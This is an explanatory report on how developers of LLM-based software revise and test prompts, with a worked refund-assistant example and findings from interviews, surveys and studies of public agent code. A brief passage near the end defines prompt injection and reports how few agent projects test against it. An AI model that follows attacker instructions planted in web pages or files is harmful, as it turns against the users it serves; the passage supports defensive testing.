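# Reliability of software whose behaviour is specified by prompts rather than tests

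## Software that takes its instructions from a prompt

Many applications now contain a large language model, a program that receives text and returns text. Their developers control what the model does by writing instructions, called prompts, in ordinary language. A customer-service assistant and a tool that summarises meetings may run on the same model and differ mainly in their prompts. The standard way to test ordinary software has long been to store some inputs with their correct outputs and have a computer check that the software produces them. People who write prompts often test less formally, by trying the prompt, reading the output and adjusting the wording. The reliability of software built this way depends on how much its behaviour changes between runs, wordings and models, and on how many of the resulting faults its developers can catch.

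### What a model receives and returns

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its model Claude. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 128,000 can be the reply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

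An application sends the model a request over the internet and gets back a record containing the generated text. The model keeps no memory between requests (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Promptware Engineering*), so the application has to send its standing instructions, called the system prompt, every time. *Prompts are Programs* (Guy, de Halleux and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-line example, which tells the model that it will receive a sentence and a word from it, and must return the word's part of speech. The application can send the same two lines with any sentence.

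OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* calls the developer's instructions "developer messages" and ranks them above messages from users. It compares the two kinds of message to a function and its arguments. The comparison is limited because a computer carries out a function's code exactly, while a developer message makes some replies more likely than others.

Part of a prompt usually changes with each request. A prompt template is a prompt with named slots, which ordinary code fills with, say, a customer's order date before sending the prompt to the model. OpenAI advises developers to keep prompts in the application's code, where changes to them go through the same review and tests as any other change.

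The software picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, the software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

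Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee repeatable replies, although the top token almost always wins near zero. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at 0. The setting is also being phased out. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it from requests to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the same instruction for those two models. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any custom value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Some services also accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random choices, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response.

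A developer can often keep the model fixed by using a snapshot, a fixed version that an application requests by name. The name usually includes a date, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. OpenAI strongly recommends that production applications specify a snapshot, because even two snapshots from the same family can give different results. Replies from a single snapshot will still vary.

### Prompt programs

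Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 developers for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* and argue that some prompts are programs. They define a prompt program as a prompt that accepts variable inputs, that a model can interpret to perform actions or generate output, and that runs inside a software application or other code. One of their examples is a prompt, written before the meetings take place, that takes a meeting transcript and an attendee's name and returns a list of that person's tasks and deadlines. The definition covers chatbots, as well as agents, in which the model calls on other software to carry out a user's request.

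A prompt program may run thousands of times on inputs its author never sees, and its outputs may go straight to a customer or into another program. The term excludes one-off chats, such as pasting an error message into ChatGPT and asking for help, because the person writes the prompt for a single input, reads the answer and can discard it if it is wrong.

Guy and colleagues count software as a prompt program only if it calls a language model while it runs, so code does not qualify just because an AI wrote it. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a function that counts the days between two dates. The function is ordinary software because it runs without a model. The developer can read it line by line, and if it has a bug today, it will have the same bug tomorrow. The coding assistant is itself a prompt program if, as is usual, its makers wrote its instructions in advance for requests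 they had not seen.

Now take an online shop that wants an assistant to answer refund requests. Its developer might write this template:

```
You answer refund requests for an online shop. Follow the policy below.
Reply in valid JSON with the fields "decision", "clause" and "message".
In "clause", give the number of the policy clause you rely on.
Never promise a refund after 30 days.
```

Policy: {policy}
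Ordered: {order_date}  Delivered: {delivery_date}  Today: {today}
Customer's request: {request}
```

The first four lines are the system prompt, identical for every customer. Code fills the slots in curly brackets. JSON is a text format that puts data into named fields so that other programs can read them. Here the shop's payment system reads the decision and the customer reads the message. A good reply to a late request might look like this:

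```
{"decision": "refuse", "clause": "4.2",
 "message": "I'm sorry, but the return period for your kettle has ended."}
```

A requirement is one property that the outputs should have, whether or not the prompt states it. The shop cares most about three: the assistant must return valid JSON, cite the policy clause it relies on, and never promise a refund after 30 days. The shop surely has others that nobody wrote down, such as that the assistant shouldn't insult anyone.

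### Why the usual kind of test fits badly

Before the shop had an assistant, it might have had a small function that took two dates and returned "true" if a refund was still possible. An automated test for that function consists of a stored input and a check that a computer runs. For example, the developer stores 1 March and 5 April, which are 35 days apart, with the expected result, "false". The computer runs the function, and the test passes if the actual result matches the expected one. Developers rerun their tests after every change. If a result that was acceptable before the change no longer is, they have found a regression.

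This works because ordinary code typically gives the same output under identical conditions, as Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*. Engineers can usually control the exceptions, such as those that arise when several processes run at once. Some tests are "flaky", meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next though nobody has changed the code, but programmers can often trace the cause, such as the order in which the tests ran. Liang and colleagues judge the same diagnosis harder for prompt programs, because developers understand little of how the model behaves.

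So a single pass is weaker evidence of reliability for the refund assistant than for the date function. Suppose the assistant handles a tricky request correctly nine times in ten. One trial run will most likely pass, and the developer will move on. But the chance of succeeding on ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Researchers call this pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task.

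Repeating each test deals with part of that, but the comparison itself still needs one recognisable right answer. A customer could reasonably be told "I'm sorry, but the return period for your kettle has ended" or "You bought this more than 30 days ago, so we can't refund it." A test that stores the first sentence and demands an exact match will fail the second. Ma and colleagues conclude that other methods, such as a score for similarity of meaning, need to supplement or replace checks of the form "expected == actual". Inputs cause a similar problem. A programmer can rename a variable throughout a piece of code and know that the results will stay the same, but rewording a prompt may change the results even if its meaning stays the same. The size of that change is called prompt sensitivity.

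The most fundamental difficulty is establishing what the correct output is. In the textbook account, a specification states what a program should do, and programmers write code to meet it. Tests take their expected results from the specification, so a mismatch is evidence of a fault in the code. Liang and colleagues write that in prompt programming, prompts "serve as both the specification and implementation". The sentence "Never promise a refund after 30 days" is both the shop's statement of what it wants and the instruction that runs. If the developer has no other record of what the shop wants, they have nothing independent to compare the output with.

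A customer asks for a refund 33 days after ordering a kettle and 28 days after it arrived, and the assistant approves it. This may or may not be a fault, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery. This is an example of underspecification, where a prompt omits a requirement and so several inconsistent behaviours all fit it. A developer can't tell from the output alone whether the model broke a rule or had none to follow. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when something is wrong, but Chen and colleagues observe that a model will attempt a response regardless, and that the response may be subtly incorrect.

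The contrast with conventional software can be exaggerated. Many ordinary programs have no adequate written specification, and the shop has a refund policy apart from the prompt. If clause 4.2 of that policy counts the deadline from delivery, the approval was right, and the developer can check this. How much of the problem remains depends on the requirement. The shop can find or write an independent standard for the deadline, but it probably has only the developer's sense of what sounds right to judge whether a message is sympathetic enough to an angry customer.

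Better models won't remove this difficulty, though they may reduce some of the others. Liang and colleagues expect the fragility of prompts to matter less as models improve, but they expect the ambiguity of natural language to keep causing uncertainty. A model that followed the 30-day rule every time would still have to pick a date to count from.

### What code can check in the refund assistant

Much of the application is still ordinary code. Ma and colleagues divide such an application into an outer shell, which handles jobs like reading formats and extracting fields, a layer that assembles the prompt, and the model at the core. Conventional tests apply directly to the shell. The shop can test that its code puts the right delivery date into the right slot without running the model. The model's replies are harder to test, and how much ordinary tests can check differs for each of the shop's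 requirements.

| Requirement | What code can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | The text parses, and all the fields are there with permitted values | Nothing |
| Cites the clause it relies on | The clause number exists in the policy | Whether that clause supports the decision |
| No promise of a refund after 30 days | The decision field is not "approve" when the dates are too far apart | Whether the wording of the message amounts to a promise |

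Valid JSON is the easy requirement, and some providers can enforce it. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature returns data in JSON, and Anthropic offers JSON outputs that match a format the developer specifies. Where Anthropic's feature isn't available, the company tells developers to validate the output in their own code. A reply in valid JSON can still be wrong, for example by refunding the wrong person.

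The citation is hard to check fully. Suppose the assistant turns down a late return and cites clause 5.1 instead of 4.2. Code can confirm that clause 5.1 exists, but a reader has to check what it says to see that it covers damaged goods and has no bearing on a late return. Even that reader can judge only whether the clause would justify the decision, while the shop's wording requires that the model relied on it. That depends on how the model produced the answer, and models' explanations of their own outputs don't necessarily match the reasoning behind them, as Liang and colleagues note from earlier research.

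The decision field lets the shop test the 30-day rule with code that subtracts one date from another and rejects any approval that comes too late. To write that check, the developer has to choose which date to count from, which the prompt left open, so the check supplies a small part of the missing specification. It will not catch a reply whose decision field reads "refuse" but whose message tells the customer, "Don't worry, you'll have your money back by Friday." A search for the word "refund" would miss that sentence and would wrongly flag a polite refusal that contained the word.

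A person or a model has to read the text to check what remains. In manual inspection, which developers often call a "vibe check", the developer looks through some of the outputs and forms an opinion. Repeating this after every edit to the prompt is called prompt iteration. The developer can also use a model judge, a second language model that scores the outputs against written criteria. Either kind of scoring can be part of an evaluation suite (or "evals"), a stored set of inputs with a way to score the outputs, which the developer runs again after each change. The suite needs criteria, which somebody has to invent for a prompt program, and one developer whom Liang and colleagues interviewed found it difficult to "quantify the concept of good".

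## How developers revise prompts and check them by reading outputs

Developers can often recognise a bad reply when they read it, even if they can't define a good one in advance, and prompt iteration relies on this. The developer writes a short prompt, runs it on a few inputs, reads the replies, adds an instruction to deal with whatever went wrong, and reads the new replies.

Liang and colleagues' 20 interviews give the most detailed description of this cycle. Participants talked through a prompt program they had recently written, and 17 of them opened the prompt during the interview. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing an existing one. They labelled passages, grouped the labels, and kept looking for different kinds of developer until new interviews stopped adding anything, which left them with 15 observations. Because they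 recruited partly through their own social networks, the study is good evidence of what happens on some projects but not of how often it happens.

### The steps, and what disappears between them

Eleven of the 20 participants began with a basic prompt that described the task and how a person would naturally go about it. Such a prompt is a few sentences long and leaves out much of what the developer wants, often because the developer hasn't worked it out yet. One participant said, "I knew what I wanted 20% of the time," and learned the rest by watching the model.

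Next, the developer needs inputs to run the prompt on. A participant who was building a tool to summarise voice memos talked into a phone for ten minutes and checked whether the summary made sense. Inputs made up on the spot are lost unless somebody saves them. Many developers do save some, and 14 of the 20 put together their own datasets. Even then, they were guessing what users would send. Another participant said a prompt had seemed really good until they tried it on a completely different set of inputs and got terrible results.

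After revising a prompt, developers read the outputs to judge them, as thirteen participants did. Developers usually do not write down their verdict or the standard they used to reach it.

After judging the output, the developer revises the prompt, typically by adding an instruction that participants called a "guideline", a "rule" or a "mandate". One participant wanted a model to explain code simply and told it to write for a sixth grader. The explanations came out too long, so the participant added that sixth graders don't really like reading, and "for some reason" the explanations got shorter. The prompt doesn't record that this sentence was added to shorten them.

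Finally, the developer runs the new version and compares it with the old one, if the old one still exists. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*. They drew on unused parts of 16 of the earlier interviews, watched eight graduate students edit their own prompts for up to an hour each, and collected 50 survey responses. Only one participant wrote down what each change was, and only two could recover the reason for a change, one of them from memory. A student who was testing an agent on several models forgot which model an earlier run had used and had to look it up in the project's stored code. Another switched between the old and new outputs on screen, and a third described the process as "a lot of manual comparison and eyeballing".

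Existing tools could have prevented some of these losses. Of the 72 tools that Liang, Yang and colleagues reviewed, 27 helped developers recall earlier attempts, for example by keeping a prompt history, though none recorded why a prompt had changed. Participants still did most of this work by hand. Of the survey respondents who rated the item, 87% said it would be very or extremely helpful to know whether a change had unexpectedly made the prompt's behaviour worse. That figure probably overstates demand, because only respondents who had already called the wider task frequent or worth helping with saw the item.

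The cost of evaluation can also make it harder to tell which edit made the results worse. To save money, one participant in the original interviews waited until several small edits had piled up and evaluated them together.

### A patch for the refund assistant

The refund assistant's four-line prompt could have grown through this cycle. Suppose the developer starts with only the first line, which tells the model to answer refund requests and follow the policy. The developer tests it with a request to return a kettle five days too late. The assistant rightly refuses, but in a paragraph that the payment system can't read, so the developer adds a line asking for JSON. The assistant next approves a refund for a blender that arrived cracked but gives no reason, so the developer adds a line asking for the clause number. When a customer pleads for a refund on a toaster bought 40 days ago, the assistant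 approves it, so the developer adds the 30-day rule.

Some weeks after the assistant goes live, a customer complains that the message refusing a late return quoted clause 4.2 "like a lawyer". The developer adds a fifth line to the prompt: "Don't quote policy clauses at customers. Explain the decision in plain words." To check the change, the developer types in the kettle request again. The message is friendlier and has no clause number, while the "clause" field still contains 4.2, as it should. The developer then replaces the old version with the new one.

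The next customer with a cracked blender gets a refund and a kind message, but this time the "clause" field is empty. The developer meant the fifth line to cover only the message, but the model applied it to the whole reply and left out the clause that the third line requires. One of the shop's three main requirements has failed, and nobody notices because the customer sees only the message and the payment system reads only the decision.

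Here is the record that the developer didn't keep:

| Version | What the developer added | Reason | Request run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first line | | Kettle |
| 2 | Reply in JSON | The kettle reply was a paragraph | Kettle |
| 3 | Give the clause number | The blender approval had no reason | Blender |
| 4 | No refunds after 30 days | The toaster reply promised one | Toaster |
| 5 | Don't quote clauses at customers | A customer complained | Kettle |

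Nobody ran the blender request after version 3. Running it again would have taken seconds, but the developer had typed it into a test window and closed the window. Even a careful reader would have found nothing wrong with the new kettle reply. A line of code that rejects an empty "clause" field would have caught the fault without anyone reading the replies.

Developers have reported the pattern in this invented example. Eight of the 20 whom Liang and colleagues interviewed had seen a prompt's performance get worse during development, often after they added requirements. One said that a model given several guidelines would follow some and ignore others, especially when they conflicted or overlapped. Reiter's blog post *Software engineering of prompts* (May 2026) describes the same experience with systems for work such as medical or legal advice, where adding a rule to fix one failure sometimes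 leads the model to make new errors. Reiter notes that fixing bugs in ordinary software can also introduce new ones, but thinks the problem is bigger with prompts, where a seemingly trivial edit can change the outputs a great deal.

### Why the next patch is often a guess

When ordinary code goes wrong, a programmer can pause it at a chosen line and inspect its values, but a prompt can't be paused this way. Six participants in the interviews described trying more or less random changes until one seemed to work, which programmers call shotgun debugging. Eight said that a change did not always fix the error.

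Developers would revise prompts better if they could predict what a given change would do. Liang and colleagues describe developers as building a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the language model will respond to their prompt, and updating it after each run. Eleven participants weren't always confident in their mental models, including two who had written 35 and 40 prompt programs. Another participant said of predicting a model's behaviour, "I have never been confident", and didn't expect that to change. Participants also disagreed with each other about what works. Nine put examples into their prompts to get better results, while three avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Both beliefs could be right for different tasks, but a developer who has tried only one approach on a handful of inputs can't tell whether they are.

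The interviews recorded how confident the developers felt but did not test whether they could predict outputs, so some may understand their prompts better than they think, and the confident ones may understand theirs worse. The interviews also date from 2024, and models have become much more capable since, though working habits seem to have changed less. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a workshop that year still called prompting practices largely informal and said that people often learn them by trial and error. Only six people took part in that discussion, and they focused mostly on prompts that help programmers do their own work.

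The number of outputs a developer reads also matters. One participant, who worked on an agent that writes software tests, tried a prompt on 3 to 4 examples when running it by hand. Once an evaluation set-up was in place, they ran it on 50 to 100 cases, which made them more confident. This is one person's practice, but four examples will usually miss a fault that affects one request in twenty. Nine of the 20 participants ran automated tests on larger sets of cases, and five of those nine also judged outputs by reading them.

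The earliest research on the subject concerned beginners. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise as they built chatbots by writing prompts, using software that supported systematic testing. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, the ten participants designed their prompts opportunistically, tested them unsystematically and wrote instructions that didn't generalise. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) write in *Who Validates the Validators?* that the participants also drew broad conclusions from single failures and so threw out prompts that might have been good.

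But 14 of the 20 developers interviewed in 2024 had at least eight years of programming experience, and the median participant had already written ten prompt programs. Shankar and colleagues also cite a study by Arawjo and colleagues in which software developers and machine-learning academics seemed to generalise from too few outputs even after setting up an automated evaluation. Experience and good tools may help, but neither has been enough to make people look at more outputs before they decide.

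### Students who had been taught to test

Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, analysed 99 reports by third-year software engineering students on a course at one university. The students had worked in 21 teams to build and deploy applications, such as meal planners and book recommenders, in which a language model did a central part of the work. They were graded on their testing and had formal instruction in several kinds of software testing, as well as one lecture on prompt engineering, but no instruction on testing prompts in particular.

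Manual testing was still the most common. Exploratory testing ranked first, with students trying variations and unusual inputs with a goal or plan in mind. Ad hoc testing, with no plan and usually no record, came second. Fewer students wrote test cases in advance, and some wrote automated tests, generally for the code around the model, such as the functions that read its replies. Most teams combined several methods. The paper ranks the approaches without giving counts, so it doesn't show how much more common manual testing was.

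Exploratory and ad hoc testing also seem hard to tell apart in some cases. One student whose testing the researchers classed as exploratory wrote that "we mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results". Another, whose testing they classed as ad hoc, described entering prompts and judging by hand whether the responses were relevant and accurate. If some of the exploratory testing was unplanned, the students were less systematic than the ranking suggests.

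The researchers had ChatGPT pick out the relevant passages in the reports, and two people then checked every one. The sample is a bigger limitation, because students at one university are not professional developers, and each team wrote several reports, so the 99 reports do not represent 99 independent projects. Students who knew that testing counted towards their mark also had a reason to do more of it and to describe it generously. Even so, they checked the model mainly by reading outputs by hand, partly because conventional tests didn't suit it. One student wrote that techniques like unit tests "were not effective for LLM features", because the same input could produce different outputs. Reading outputs also had drawbacks, and another student reported that bugs in the model's responses were sometimes hard for someone else to re-create.

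### What reading is good for

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on manual checking may be a necessary response to how language models behave, and that it deserves support. Earlier researchers had tended to treat it as a stopgap until better metrics arrived. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models. Twelve described starting with vibe checks, and one called these checks "irreplaceable".

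Reading outputs has the advantage of speed. A developer can read five replies within a minute of writing the first prompt, before any criteria or test data exist, and will usually see straight away if the prompt is hopeless.

Developers also read outputs to judge qualities that are hard to measure. One interviewee, who was building a creative writing assistant, wanted to know whether a line of dialogue would sound like a real person when spoken aloud. The interviewee tested this systematically, running the same kind of prompt for many characters and keeping a huge spreadsheet, but marked each result out of ten according to taste.

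A reader also sees where a reply went wrong, which a score alone doesn't show. One interviewee pointed out that a result of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to act on if you don't know what caused it. Reading only partly solves this. One team gave its chatbot to a range of users, and one of them said it was patronising. The team hadn't noticed, and still couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its answers. The case also shows a weakness of vibe checks, which is that the same people will keep missing problems that don't bother them, however many outputs they read.

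The best argument for reading outputs is that people often don't know what they want until they have seen some. Shankar and colleagues found this while testing EvalGen, a program that helps developers build automated checks. EvalGen uses a language model to suggest criteria, which the developer can edit. It then generates several possible checks for each criterion, some as code and others as instructions for a model judge, while the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. This design assumes that the developer's marks are fixed.

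Nine practitioners tried the program on a prompt that extracts up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describes each in a sentence. They had 100 tweets and up to 40 minutes. Participants changed their criteria as they worked, sometimes reinterpreting an existing one and sometimes adding or dropping one. Several realised they needed to change marks they had already given. Two participants marked outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found "some rules that aren't included in the prompt" while doing so. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, regretted it and said the program should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before starting.

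People need criteria to judge outputs, but they work out those criteria as they judge, a problem Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. The researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before reading what the model produces. Some criteria even seem to depend on the particular outputs a person sees, so a different batch might have led the same person to a different list.

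The refund shop would probably go through something similar. The developer first wants messages to be polite, and marks the first three as good. The fourth apologises four times in two sentences, which is polite but irritating, so the developer decides that one apology is enough. The second message had three, so the developer now marks it as bad. The seventh tells the customer the exact day the return period ended. The developer hadn't thought to ask for that, and now wants it in every refusal. A test suite written before reading any messages would not have checked for the number of apologies or the date.

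The nine participants worked for 40 minutes on a task somebody else chose, so their criteria may have drifted more than usual. A shop manager who has answered refund requests for ten years already knows most of what a good reply contains. Some requirements, such as valid JSON, hardly drift at all. The finding is most convincing for new products and for matters of tone, where nobody has had to spell out a standard before.

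Drift in a developer's standard also gives them a reason to keep the outputs they read. If the standard rises between Monday and Thursday, Thursday's prompt may look worse than Monday's even though it is better. The standard can also fall as the developer gets used to the model's habits and stops seeing them as faults. To distinguish a change in the prompt's quality from a change in the standard, the developer has to judge both sets of outputs again by the same standard, which is possible only if somebody kept them. EvalGen's users could revise their earlier marks because the program had stored the outputs.

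Some of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed start by reading outputs and end with something other people can reuse. One, at an education company, would "dissect my vibing", asking what exactly was wrong with a disappointing output and adding the answer to a list of criteria. Another used a quick vibe check to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch with different models and settings and gave it to users to rate. The interviews make a good case for reading outputs to find criteria, but they don't show that reading works as the last check before release, because nobody measured how many faults the readers found or missed.

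### When a flawed system is good enough

Some people knowingly accept limited testing. Reiter contrasts software developers, who worry about testing a system and keeping it working for years, with people who can't program but can now use prompts to build things they previously had to hire a developer for. Most of the people Reiter knows in the second group "do not care about maintenance and are happy with limited testing", because a flawed system is still a huge improvement on having none. This is Reiter's personal observation, without data, and it excludes complex systems that need thorough testing and ten years of maintenance.

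The reasoning holds when the alternative is nothing and the person who accepts the flaws is the one who suffers from them. Someone who builds a tool to sort their own recipes will notice most mistakes and lose little from the ones they miss. The reasoning is weaker when mistakes are hard to spot, since a person may rely on a wrong answer when they would otherwise have looked up the right one. The refund shop meets neither condition. An employee used to answer the emails, so the shop is replacing a system that worked. And when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money, and the developer may never hear about it.

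## How many teams test prompts automatically

Two surveys and several studies of public code give some idea of how common automated testing is. Their percentages range from about 1% to 87%, mainly because the researchers counted different things. None counted the teams that rerun stored inputs after each prompt edit and mark the outputs automatically. Most of the figures also concern agents, so they are weaker evidence about simpler prompt programs such as a meeting summariser.

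### What developers report

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents. They recruited respondents between July and October 2025, largely through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks. They focused on the 86 respondents who had an agent in use or in a pilot, and also interviewed 20 teams whose agents had reached the same stage.

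Their best-known figure is that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". But every question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one. They could choose several methods, and 23 chose human checking, 16 chose model judges and 13 chose rules that code can apply. Twelve chose both human checking and model judges. The answers show that people check the outputs of most of these systems, but not that people do most of the checking. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

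"Human evaluation" also covers two different activities. An expert may read an agent's outputs during development to decide whether it is good enough, or a person may approve what a live agent proposes. At one company, an agent recommends how to deal with faults in live computer systems, and engineers decide whether to follow its advice. This approval can stop a bad action, but it won't show whether an edit to the prompt made bad recommendations more common unless somebody counts them.

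Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the developers compare the results. Of the five teams with a benchmark set, one wrote it from scratch with experts' answers, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

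Some teams had good reasons for not having a test set. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, and its mistakes may become apparent only much later, when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. Another team gave each client its own tools and dialogue, so a test set for one client would not have suited the next. Teams that build coding agents can test more easily because they can run the code the agent writes.

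The missing test sets matter more because the teams rely so heavily on prompts. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without training them further. Of the 53 people who answered a survey question about writing prompts, 79% wrote them by hand, either alone or with a model's help. Only 9% used an optimiser, a program that searches for a better prompt. An optimiser normally needs a way to score outputs, so those who use one probably already have some automated check.

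A larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, found more testing. It collected 1,340 responses in late November and early December 2025. Offline evaluations, which run an agent on a test set, usually before release, were reported by 52.4%, and online evaluations, which score its behaviour in real use, by 37.3%. The share reporting no evaluation at all was 29.5% overall and 22.8% among those with agents in production.

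LangChain sells software for building and evaluating agents, so people who answer its survey are probably more likely than most developers to use such tools. The sample also leans towards technology companies, where 63% of respondents worked. Offline evaluations can also be done by hand. A developer who runs 50 stored requests and reads every reply could reasonably report one, and human review (59.8%) was more common than model judges (53.3%).

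LangChain's respondents could count stored inputs without expected outputs, while Pan and colleagues required both. This may explain part of the gap between LangChain's 52.4% and the five teams in 20 that had a benchmark set. Twenty teams is also a very small sample. Five positive cases in a random sample of 20 would be compatible with a true share between about 11% and 47%.

Thirteen of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described automated tests of whole products, but they often considered such tests "bordering on useless". These included general-purpose measures such as public leaderboards and word-overlap scores. Eleven described turning their informal checks into something reusable, but most of their teams hadn't finished.

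### What public code contains

Researchers can check some of this without asking anyone, because many agents' code is on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 agent projects, each with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. They recorded which kinds of test each project contained, and a project could have several.

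| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection and similar attack tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Conventional tests mostly check ordinary code, such as the code that saves a user's settings. Many of the security tests do too. For example, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to confirm that it can't open prohibited websites, and code can enforce that rule regardless of the prompt.

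The third row comes closest to testing prompts. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has evaluations that check whether it picks the expected sequence of tools for a task. But the row also includes benchmark scripts, which a team may have written to publish a score and never run again. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a test was present, not whether it worked or anyone used it.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text on a web page or in a file gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. Even some of the tests in the last row don't seem to need a model. One project's tests check that its code puts a fixed header at the start of certain prompts and rejects file names containing suspicious characters. These measures are useful protection, but testing them doesn't show whether the model would follow the instructions in an attack that got through.

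Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, collected individual tests from 39 frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and from 439 applications built with those toolkits. They read a sample of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests to identify what each one tested. Only around 1% targeted prompts, and about 5% targeted the model. Tools and other supporting components, such as databases and data converters, accounted for 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests.

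The 1% is a share of tests, not of teams. A project with 300 tests, three of which check its prompts, would match the average even though it does test its prompts. The sample contained 382 tests, so 1% is only about four. Ten large projects supplied roughly 70% of all the application tests, and Hasan and colleagues sampled each project in proportion to its size, so those ten must dominate the result. With 439 applications and only 382 sampled tests, at least 57 applications contributed none.

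The labels probably make prompt testing look rarer than it is. Each test received one label, for its main target. One test in the study runs an agent that retrieves résumés, then uses a model to check that the output names the right company and no other. If somebody broke the agent's prompt, this test might well fail. It uses DeepEval, a library for scoring model outputs, and Hasan and colleagues gave all the DeepEval tests they found labels other than prompts. These tests made up only 1.1% of the application sample, so counting them as prompt tests would raise the share only a little. The researchers also searched only for Python functions with standard test names, so they would have missed an evaluation suite kept in a spreadsheet.

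Another choice has the opposite effect. Before reading any tests, Hasan and colleagues removed applications with fewer than two test files, which cut the number of active projects from 1,144 to 439. Some of the 705 removed may have tests under unusual names, but many presumably have almost none, and the 1% figure excludes all of them.

A large test suite can also miss much of the code that handles the model's replies. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten popular agents, chosen partly because they had tests the researchers could run. They identified every line of code that depends on the model's output, such as lines that read a reply and decide which tool to call, and measured how many of those lines run during the tests. Because a line can run without any test checking its result, they also planted small faults in this code and counted how many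 made a test fail.

On average, the tests ran 44% of the model-dependent lines and caught 34% of the planted faults. The agents varied enormously, and those with the most tests did not always do best, as these five show:

| Agent | Tests | Model-dependent lines run | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 55% | 42% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 57% | 53% |
| Browser Use | 869 | 28% | 25% |
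| Kimi Code | 595 | 93% | 71% |
| RD-Agent | 75 | 5% | 4% |

The model-dependent code was not much worse tested than the rest. On average, the tests ran 49% of the lines in a whole project. Xiong and colleagues still found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, using a tool they built to generate tests for the model-dependent code.

A test can run model-dependent code on an invented reply, without using a prompt or model, so Kimi Code's 93% would not show that its prompts work. The refund shop, for example, could use an invented reply to test that its software rejects an empty "clause" field. That test would pass however often the assistant left the field empty.

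### How developers change prompts and explain the changes

A developer has to know what an edit to a prompt was for in order to test it. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 changed prompts in 243 Python projects on GitHub up to August 2024. Each project had at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity, which leaves out most hobby projects.

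Among 1,463 individual edits that developers made to their prompts, 440 added a component, such as an instruction or an example, and only 129 removed one. A further 373 changed what an existing component meant, and 254 reworded something without changing its meaning. Of the edits that added, removed or changed a component, 60% concerned the kind of instruction or constraint that the refund shop kept adding, and only two edits changed the prompt's core task.

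Some edits introduced contradictions into prompts. One prompt contained an instruction that chapters should be "not short" and later gained the line "Keep it short!" A model flagged 205 possible contradictions, and two of the researchers confirmed 15, about 1% of the changed prompts. The model may have missed some, and an edit can make outputs worse without contradicting anything.

Developers seldom recorded why they had made a change. Only 204 of the 931 messages (21.9%) attached to commits, which are saved batches of code changes, mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Tweak prompts", so only 62, or 7% of all the messages, gave any detail.

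Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to run prompts from before and after a documented change, to see whether the change did what its author intended. They managed this in only 7 of 101 projects. Many of the others had no tests for the parts of the program that use the model, and many prompts had slots that only a user or a database could fill. The share of teams that tested their prompts may be higher than 7%, since some may have kept their test inputs private. But a newcomer who edited a prompt in one of the other 94 projects would have had no ready-made way to check the result.

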